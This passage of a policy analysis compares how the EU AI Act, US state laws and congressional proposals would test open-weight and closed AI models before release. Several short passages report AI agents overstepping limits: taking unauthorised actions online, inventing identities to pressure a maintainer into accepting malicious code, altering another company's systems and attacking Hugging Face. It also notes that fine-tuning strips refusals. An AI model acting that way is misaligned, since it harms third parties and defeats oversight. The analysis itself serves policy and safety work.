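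The government could also reduce the delay by reviewing open models later. The order places the review before the developer starts selling access, because that is when a closed model becomes available. For an open model, publishing the weights is the irreversible step. The government could receive the weights on the day paid access opens and test the model while the developer earns money from the hosted service. Moonshot and Z.ai waited 11 to 14 days between opening paid access and publishing the weights of their recent models, so a 30-day review would add 16 to 19 days to such a schedule. Customers would have access to an untested model during the review, but the developer could still withdraw it.

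Exemption may put developers of open models at a disadvantage. Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appear to be "government-approved". Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. A bank choosing between a model the government has tested and one it refused to consider may well pick the first. The administration could address this worry by letting any developer of a sufficiently capable model volunteer for the review, which would place no burden on other developers.

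### What a test can still change

Oktenli's main technical argument is that a federal test of an open model would become obsolete within days, because users fine-tune the weights, compress them, connect them to tools and produce thousands of variants. He expects such a test to give people false confidence, and would concentrate government testing on systems in use, with their tools, permissions and network access.

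Testing only the version that the developer plans to publish risks creating false confidence. A worst-case test like OpenAI's for gpt-oss would still be useful after someone removed the model's refusals. Testing systems in use is worthwhile for a hospital or bank that wants to know whether its AI agent is safe, but it cannot protect them from criminals, who will not submit their systems for inspection.

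He also points out that the most serious recent incidents involved closed models. On the day of the company briefing, UK AISI disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Nextgov. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. These incidents are a good reason to test closed models, but they provide little evidence on whether publishing a model's weights would make it safer.

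In July Meta began selling access to Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. Meta later disclosed that the testing company's setup error had let the model reach the internet during a security test, and that the model had altered another company's systems. MacCarthy argues that it makes little sense for version 1.2 to be exempt from the same testing just because Meta plans to publish its weights. Publishing the weights doesn't change what the model can do, and it ends Meta's control over how people use it.

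He is less convincing when he answers the objection that testing open models is pointless because users can remove their safeguards. He says closed models have the same weakness, since others can fine-tune them or copy their abilities by distillation. But a closed developer keeps control of its fine-tuning service, and distillation produces a separate model without changing the original. A better answer is that the planned benchmark measures how well a model can hack, so its result matters whether or not the safeguards last.

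The timing of a test matters much more for open models because developers cannot withdraw them after release. The government could take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market in June because Anthropic still controlled them. If a review of a closed model misses a dangerous ability that is discovered two months later, the developer can limit the damage to those two months. A month of testing can therefore prevent much more harm before an open release than before a closed one, but the reported exemption leaves open models untested.

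The order gives the government no power to block a release that goes badly in testing, so supporters of the exemption can fairly ask what a test would change. MacCarthy accepts that a review must be backed by a ban to have real force, and he thinks the government could enforce one through Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. The journalist Tony Peng, whom he quotes, expects copies to spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. A ban would probably keep most businesses away from a dangerous model, but it would do little to stop criminals who had already saved a copy.

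A bad test result before release would be useful even without a ban. The developer might hold back the weights or release the model in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 without a government order. The trusted partners would also get their head start. A developer could ignore the result, but it would then be releasing the weights knowing what the government had found. These benefits seem worth a delay of a few weeks, given that the scheme is voluntary and has a high threshold. The arguments for the exemption mostly show that the scheme is too narrow to deal with Chinese models.

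Even if the framework included open models, it would leave biology untested, because the June order covers only hacking. MacCarthy says Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model gave him instructions. MacCarthy doesn't report whether they would have worked. Government biologists could settle that kind of question by testing models before release.

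## Enacted laws that reach open models above a threshold

The White House framework is voluntary, but the European Union and three American states have passed binding laws for developers. These laws mostly classify models by the amount of computing used to train them, so a large open-weight model can face the same rules as a closed one.

### The European exemption and where it ends

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if it generates language, or turns text into images or video, and its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. Models trained with that much computation typically have about a billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as gpt-oss-120b.

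*Article 53* of the Act gives providers of these models four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. A developer is exempt from the first two if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Such a developer also doesn't need to appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. The copyright policy and the summary are still required because, as the Commission explains, publishing weights reveals little about the training data.

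This exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". *Article 51* presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that create this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, which may be before training finishes. Early notice is particularly useful for open-weight models because regulators could learn of one well before anyone can download it.

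The provider then has four more duties under *Article 55*:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to produce harmful behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and its hardware against attacks and theft.

The security duty matters mostly before release, while the developer can still withhold the weights. The duty to evaluate matters more, but the article does not specify whether testers must fine-tune the model as an attacker would. One Commission rule suits open weights well, because it requires a developer contesting classification to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, rather than argue that its safeguards make the model safe.

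Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a Code of Practice, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* makes no distinction here between open and closed models. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance in some other way. The Commission warns that such developers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

### What the Commission can enforce

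The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained its main enforcement powers a year later. It can now demand information, test a model itself, require a developer to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would not affect copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to Kimi K2, released in July 2025, but not to gpt-oss, released on 5 August.

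The Act also applies to developers outside Europe, and offering a free download counts as placing a model on the market. A developer can avoid this by clearly excluding the EU, but a company that then builds the model into a product it sells in Europe becomes the model's provider and takes on the duties.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, did not change the exemption. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks every passage that the package changed, and it marks none in Articles 51 and 53.

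### Why Kimi K3's licence probably fails

A developer below the 10^25 threshold can still lose the exemption because of its model's licence. Kimi K3's licence requires some companies that sell access to models as a service to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, as Willison reported when the weights came out. The requirement applies if the company and its affiliates have earned more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.

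Under the Commission's guidelines, a free and open-source licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. Disqualifying terms include separate commercial licences for particular uses and extra licensing once a product passes a certain number of users. K3's clause closely resembles both, so K3 probably doesn't qualify. Willison notes that Moonshot itself calls the model "open weight", not "open source".

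The older K2 licence is harder to judge. It only required very large commercial users to display the name "Kimi K2" in their products. The guidelines allow terms that ensure attribution, but the Commission might object that this one depends on the size of the user's business.

Moonshot's paid service would not by itself disqualify either model, because the guidelines allow developers to sell optional services alongside a free download. They also allow narrow restrictions on dangerous uses. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

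### California, New York and Illinois

California's first attempt at a law of this kind, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. Supporters of open models objected that no developer can shut down a copy on someone else's computer. The legislature narrowed the rule to copies under the developer's control, which answered the objection but meant the rule no longer covered published weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing partly that smaller models could be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

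A year later he signed SB 53, which has no shutdown rule. New York's RAISE Act was stricter when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but the legislature then amended it to resemble California's law. The original maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the amendment cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

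| | EU AI Act (systemic risk) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Training compute | Over 10^25 operations, or designation | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Annual revenue for the full duties | No threshold | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
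| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the figure for California's fines, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives New York's 72-hour deadline.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets two levels of duty. Any developer that has trained a model above the compute threshold must report serious incidents and, when it releases a new model, publish a short transparency report with basic facts such as supported languages and intended uses. Developers above the revenue threshold must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments in each transparency report. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1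 billion in damage, in a single incident.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which clearly covers a download. The law lets a developer disregard the risk from information that people could already find elsewhere, but only if the source is something other than a general-purpose AI model. This limits one of the arguments OpenAI used for releasing gpt-oss, because a developer can't dismiss a danger on the grounds that another open model already gives the same answers.

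Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California's legislators had considered requiring audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement in response to opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

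Meeting these requirements does not mean that a model has passed a test. In California, a developer writes its own framework, and according to an Assembly analysis of an earlier draft, the bill did not prescribe "any particular standards" for such plans. A company could set a lenient limit, follow its framework, publish an alarming result and release the weights the same day, since the report is due "before, or concurrently with" release. An annual audit may come months after the weights are public.

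Publication still has some value because SB 53 would require a large developer to describe how it sets thresholds like the one gpt-oss had to stay below, which OpenAI never disclosed. But developers may redact their documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, so outsiders could still be unable to check the decision. The European law comes closer to a test because it requires evaluation and lets the Commission order changes, but Article 55 sets no maximum score.

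### Which laws reach DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model from 2026, shows how the thresholds work in practice. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and trained on 33 trillion tokens before its final training stages. The Commission's guidelines estimate training compute, C, with the formula

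C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The Commission gives this formula for models that use all their parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model such as V4-Pro, the experts that a token skips do no arithmetic for it, so P should be the 49 billion parameters in use:

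6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations.

That is 3% below the European threshold and less than a tenth of the American one. (Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.2 × 10^26, above both.) The same calculation for two of Moonshot's models uses 15.5 trillion tokens for K2, from *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), and assumes that K3 trained on as many tokens as V4-Pro:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | EU threshold | US state threshold |
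|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Borderline | Below |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 33 trillion (assumed) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Above | Below |

These figures leave out the final stages of training, which also count. Only another trillion tokens or so would push V4-Pro over the European threshold. But much of the final-stage work may not count, because DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one. The guidelines let developers exclude the computing used to train the parent models in a distillation. They also accept estimates that are up to 30% off, which is ten times V4-Pro's distance from the threshold, so DeepSeek could honestly report the model as above or below the threshold.

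If V4-Pro is over the threshold, DeepSeek can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, and DeepSeek estimates in its report that V4-Pro is three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. The Commission would decide whether that lag is enough. It doesn't treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, so the limit rises as closed models improve, which is also a weakness of Moonshot's rule for K3.1 Pro.

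The full European duties almost certainly apply to Kimi K3, while California's and New York's laws probably don't, whatever Moonshot's revenue. K3 would have crossed the European threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, roughly what Moonshot used for the much smaller K2. Reaching the two states' threshold of 10^26 operations would have taken about 160 trillion tokens, or an unusually large amount of later training.

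### Why compute and revenue are poor guides to danger

Lawmakers use training compute because developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with further training, roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 in the British hacking tests. It can break into a simulated company network, but it is still below the American threshold unless the further training used several times as much compute as K3's original run.

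A fixed threshold also covers less each year because training becomes more efficient. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, says Moonshot put the efficiency gain from K2 to K3 at about 2.5 times. Across the industry, the compute needed to develop a model of a given ability falls about threefold every year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Epoch AI reports that xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model estimated to exceed 10^26 operations. If efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, a developer could match Grok-3 with about 10^25 operations by spring 2027, a tenth of California's threshold.

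The largest companies keep spending more on training, and Epoch AI expects around 30 models above 10^26 operations of training compute by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The American threshold could therefore cover many models that are no longer at the frontier while missing efficient ones that are close to it. The EU can correct for this by changing its threshold or designating individual models. California's law provides only for yearly recommendations on its scope, so the legislature would have to make any change.

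Revenue is a reasonable measure of how much compliance work a company can pay for, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is. Open-weight models earn far less than their share of usage would suggest, so a company that specialises in them is less likely to reach $500 million in revenue. If a company below that threshold trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, California would require a basic report on the model's languages and intended uses but no assessment of catastrophic risk. Meta, Nvidia and Amazon would have to provide both, because their revenue from other businesses counts. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

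New York's original law relied less on revenue, defining large developers as those that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing. It also explicitly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to produce. This approach would have fit open-weight developers better, since some spend heavily on training but earn little from their models. Thresholds based on measured ability would address the problem more directly, but a model would have to be tested before anyone knew which rules applied.

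### Who is responsible for a modified model

Under the European guidelines, a company that significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk becomes the provider of the modified model. As a rough test, a change counts as significant if it took more than a third as much computing as training the original model.

Cursor's coding agent Composer 2 would easily meet that test. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) says that Cursor used Kimi to help build it. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Lee Robinson of Cursor as saying that only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model came from the base model. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the base model's, which is nine times what the test requires.

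Composer 2 may also have crossed the systemic-risk threshold even if its base did not. Under the guidelines, a model's total includes the computing used to produce any weights its developer started from. If the base took 3 × 10^24 operations, as K2's main training did, the finished model would total about 1.2 × 10^25. Cursor would then take on the full European duties, which the base model's developer never had.

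The one-third test works less well for the modifications that cause the most concern. O'Brien and his colleagues attacked their filtered models with up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. The same amount of training on Kimi K3 would take about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. If K3's training took only 10^25 operations, the one-third threshold would be about 18,000 times higher than that. Someone could therefore remove all of K3's refusals, or restore some missing hacking skill, while staying far below the threshold.

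The Commission could still call such a change significant, because the one-third figure is only indicative. But it would have to find the person responsible, who may be an anonymous user of a file-sharing site. It would make more sense to hold the original developer responsible for anticipating small changes. The guidelines partly support this, since they justify the one-third test on the grounds that a developer can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications would affect risk. Removing refusals takes little compute, is common and is easy to foresee, so a developer that ignores it has not properly assessed the risk of publishing its weights.

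US state laws leave a wider gap. California defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, which seems to leave out someone who uses little compute to modify another developer's model. New York's law excludes companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). This protects small businesses that use open weights, but a host can also offer a model without safeguards and have no duties under the law.

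The original developer may still have to report an incident involving a modified copy, though the developer of an open-weight model will often know very little about the incident. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she wrote that such a report could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

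## Proposals to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed

Current laws leave most decisions about dangerous models to their developers. California accepts a company's own risk assessment, and the EU requires an evaluation but sets no maximum score. Two of the largest American developers and several members of Congress want outsiders to test the most capable models.

In its July 2026 statement on open weights, Anthropic called for mandatory safety tests on every sufficiently capable model before release, whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Dario Amodei, who wrote the statement, doesn't want the law to assume open models are more dangerous than closed ones, because he thinks testing should settle the question. He opposes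 banning American companies from using Chinese open models, since the people who carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

Amodei worries less about misuse than about an authoritarian government building stronger AI than the United States and using it for military dominance or repression. Testing before release would not prevent that, because a government could train such a model in secret. To counter that danger, he proposes tighter controls on chip exports and action against large-scale distillation.

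The July statement doesn't specify a tester, a threshold, or what would happen to a model that failed. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic had proposed a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. With open-weight models, the government could only block the release, because published weights can't be recalled.

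### Who tests, and who can stop a release

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law eight days before Anthropic's June proposal. OpenAI also wants mandatory evaluations before the most capable models are released publicly. CAISI would carry them out once it had enough staff and expertise, but it could only recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings, explain its response and make the final decision. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, considers this closer to advice than to a real barrier to release.

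Congress has three main proposals before it. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a draft, and Don Beyer, one of its sponsors, said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text (Office of Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

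All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The table compares them with the two companies' proposals. Its FRONTIER row is based on the July text.

| Proposal | Who tests | What triggers a test | What happens on failure | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
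| Anthropic | Unspecified | Planned release of a "sufficiently capable" model | Government can block or reverse the deployment | Same tests as closed models |
| OpenAI | CAISI | Planned public release of one of the most capable models | CAISI recommends changes; developer decides | No separate rule for testing |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Training above 10^26 operations by a very large developer | Commerce Secretary can suspend the model in an emergency | Publishing weights can require a new risk assessment |
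| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Planned release of an advanced model | No release without approval | No separate rule reported |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Planned internal use or release of a frontier model | Commerce Secretary can block release | No separate rule reported |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the clearest example of how such a law could treat open weights. It defines deployment broadly enough to include a download. If a developer first sells access to a model and later publishes the weights, the publication can count as a "substantial modification" that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This rule would fit the practice of companies like Moonshot and Z.ai, which have recently sold access to their models before publishing the weights. The regulator would have 180 days after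 the law passed to write criteria for which changes count as substantial.

The July bill still wouldn't guarantee testing before a model's weights are released. Lori Trahan's office (2026) explains that developers would have to publish a transparency report "before or when" deploying a new or substantially modified model, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer could therefore publish the report and the weights together. The private verifiers would assess the company's safety framework, governance and handling of risks. That assessment is broader than a test of one model, but less useful for deciding whether to release that model.

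In 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an earlier, stricter Senate bill that would require developers above a compute threshold to have their models tested by the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer that didn't comply could not release its model, even as open source.

### The argument for testing before release

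The case for mandatory testing is particularly simple for open weights:

1. Models are getting better at tasks that could help someone cause great harm.
2. Nobody can withdraw weights after publication.
3. Users can remove a model's safeguards.
4. The decision to publish must therefore rest on evidence gathered beforehand.

The evidence that dangerous abilities are rising is strongest for hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro broke into simulated networks far harder than the ones gpt-oss had failed to break into fifteen months earlier. In biology, the evidence comes mostly from written tests, which are a poor guide to what a novice could do in a laboratory. GLM-5.3 also apparently caused little harm in its first month, which suggests that greater ability doesn't automatically lead to greater harm.

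The permanence of a release makes it worth waiting for information. Suppose a test delays a release at a cost of D to the developer and its users. If q is the chance that the test finds a danger and stops the release, and L is the harm this would prevent, the test is worthwhile when

q × L > D.

L is the harm people could do with a closed model before its developer withdrew it, but for an open model it includes the harm they could do with copies for years. L is much smaller if another company soon publishes an equally capable model. Stopping one American release might then prevent only a few months of harm, although defenders could use those months to repair their software.

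Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so a good test must measure the model after tampering. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI assess the model's safeguards and the risk of "the deployed system". That makes sense for a closed model, but it could give an open one credit for refusals that users will soon remove. OpenAI also wants assessments to consider how a company deploys its model, which would let CAISI ignore removable safeguards. A law that covers both kinds of model should require testers to ignore them.

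The first three points make a good case for testing, but they don't show that it should be compulsory. That depends on whether developers would test properly without a law. RAND's finding that most open-weight model families met none of its criteria suggests that many would not.

Legal liability might persuade more companies to test voluntarily. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, and OpenAI's blueprint would preserve liability for severe harms. But Khan points out that paying damages doesn't undo a catastrophe. Liability is also harder to enforce for open weights, because victims may not know which model an attacker used. A pandemic could cause far more damage than any developer could pay for.

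### Capture and the burden on smaller companies

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, arguing that it uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow, driving out startups and open models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replies that the company tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models.

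These exemptions protect most small developers, but they do less for a well-funded open-weight company that is catching up with Anthropic, the kind of competitor Anthropic has most reason to fear. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth for startups entering the frontier. Whether these requirements keep companies out depends on the threshold at which they apply and on who pays for them.

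The July text of the FRONTIER Act has three tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has basic reporting duties. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Verification by a licensed organisation applies only to "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period.

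A company in the top tier can easily afford a thorough worst-case test, even if it costs several million dollars. The thresholds are more likely to miss dangerous models than to burden a small business, because training becomes more efficient every year. Yet the U.S. House of Representatives text lets the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them.

Kahn answers Sacks by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weak evidence about frontier AI, where training a model costs far more than opening a restaurant and there are only about five leading American developers.

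Companies could also shape the tests to their advantage. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop some of its methods with developers and rely partly on measurements they supplied. Khan argues that even a neutral law would then serve the industry, because whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. For example, closed developers might favour a benchmark that gives too much credit for refusals and monitoring. Khan recommends that CAISI publish its methods, have independent researchers check them and keep the final say over their content.

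People also disagree about who should do the testing. Khan thinks the government could test the models itself, since there are so few frontier companies and a private auditor takes money from the company it examines. In *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports private verification, argues for a competitive market of verifiers whom the government holds accountable for results. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, on the earlier House draft, favours private verifiers because the necessary tests "don't exist yet".

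Competition might produce better tests, but companies could also shop for the most lenient verifier. To prevent this, the FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved lacked adequate protection, unless it had already identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix. For an open-weight model, that penalty would come after the weights were public. Government testing therefore seems the better choice for these models, at least while few developers are near the frontier.

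### Queues and the race with China

Sacks's phrase "a DMV for AI" refers to the state offices that license American drivers, which are notorious for their long queues. He predicts that models would face similar waits for approval and that American companies would fall behind China, which "will not adopt the same constraints".

Epoch AI's forecasts allow a rough check. It expects about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, or about 57 new ones a year. If each review took 30 days, the average number under review at once would be

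57 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 4.7.

The government would need about five testing teams, plus spare capacity for busy periods. Khan says the earlier House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. If all of it went to testing, that would be about $1.75 million per model. That should pay for the computing, but CAISI has other work and must compete with AI companies for specialists. Congress could prevent a long queue by paying for enough testers, though repeat tests of updated models would add to their work.

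OpenAI's deadline would protect developers from a slow regulator. Khan objects that the testing requirement would then be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. Automatic permission is especially risky for open weights because their release can't be reversed. A better rule would let the developer sell monitored access once the deadline passed but make it wait for the test results before publishing the weights.

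Kahn responds to Sacks's point about China by noting that Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones. But labelling is much less of a burden than a month of testing. The size of the American lead is more relevant. The best closed American models are several months ahead of the best Chinese open ones, so they would keep most of their lead after a month's delay.

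American open-weight developers have less time to spare. Amazon's Ergo already trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro when it came out, and another month's delay would have made it less attractive to customers who could already download Kimi. Sacks's objection is therefore strongest for the American open models that the White House wants the world to adopt. Testing them while the developer sells access would shorten the delay.

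### No agreed pass mark

A licence requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint never defines "severe risk", even though its rules on evaluation and whistleblowers depend on the term. Such definitions can take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

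The U.S. House of Representatives text does offer a standard. A developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level if the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains. If B is the expected benefit, H the harm from a catastrophe and p its probability, the model passes when

B > p × H, or p < B / H.

Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the probability of catastrophe is below 1%. But the tests produce scores, such as the number of exploits a model can write, and nobody has a reliable way to turn those into a probability. If one expert estimates 0.1% and another 5%, their estimates lead to opposite decisions. For open weights, the probability also has to account for what other people might do with modified copies.

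Setting a limit is easier for hacking than for alignment. A regulator could base a hacking limit on the kind of network a model can break into without help, and revise it as defences improve. Researchers have no accepted way to measure whether a model might escape human control. This is a good reason not to make a licence depend on an alignment score yet, but developers could still run alignment tests and publish the results.

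The lack of a pass mark is most a problem for the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, because they let officials refuse a release based on an evaluation. OpenAI's blueprint avoids this problem by leaving the decision to the developer. Congress could start by requiring tests in all three areas and let the government block a model only in areas where the tests are good enough, which would probably include hacking first.

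It also takes time to write standards. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, routine testing would begin in mid-2028. If open-weight models lag closed ones by six months, they would by then match the best closed models of early 2028.

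State laws will matter during that wait. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace the states' rules on frontier safety. Khan warns that this could leave a gap if the state laws lapsed before CAISI was ready. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argued that the earlier House draft would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. As of December, none of the three proposals would displace stronger state laws. A statement from Sara Jacobs's office describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling".

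### Danger before release

METR argued in 2025 that a model can be dangerous before its developer releases it. Thieves might steal the weights, employees might misuse the model, or the model might act against its developer's wishes while running inside the company. A test just before release would come too late to prevent any of these.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models is an example of the danger from models that a company uses internally. Kahn reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks and began monitoring more closely. The SAFE AI Act would address this kind of danger most directly, because its evaluators would test models before the company used them internally. The July FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to explain how they use risk assessments to decide whether to run a model internally.

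Someone who steals a closed model can publish its weights, and this is as permanent as an official release. Testing before publication does not prevent theft, so a developer also needs good security from the time it trains a model with dangerous abilities.

METR's point is a reason to test models earlier as well as before release. Testing before release still matters because publishing the weights lets anyone with suitable hardware misuse a model, not just the company's staff. The developer should also test the final version, because later training can add abilities that an early test would miss, as it did between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro.

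### Developers outside the law's reach

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where American regulators can't require a test. The FRONTIER Act would probably exempt them anyway, because it uses the same compute threshold as California's and New York's laws.

Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to work, so "even the CCP would need to be on board". He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible, because preventing them is in China's interest too. This is plausible, since a pandemic could spread to China wherever it began. Cooperation against hacking would be harder, because governments use hacking themselves and may not want to reveal what they know about a model's abilities.

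Anthropic also sees chip controls as an indirect way to slow the training of models that American law can't reach. Amodei argues that without American chips, China can't build models more powerful than those of the United States. Even if he is right, an open model can be dangerous without being the world's most powerful, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's results in the British hacking tests showed.

In October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on AI hacking technology. These could keep some dangerous tools from foreign users. But unlike the shared testing that Amodei wants, export controls can work without giving other governments any information about the models.

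The effect on open weights would depend on how Chinese officials treated general-purpose models. If the ban covered only programs built to produce malware, it probably wouldn't apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro. If it covered every model that can write an exploit, Chinese companies might be unable to publish any strong programming model. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights about three weeks after Beijing proposed the controls.

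For now, other governments depend largely on Chinese developers' willingness to cooperate. Moonshot's filtering of K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 are some signs of that willingness. CAISI and UK AISI could ask for copies of such models while the models are available only as paid services. The companies could refuse, but those that want Western customers would have a reason to agree.
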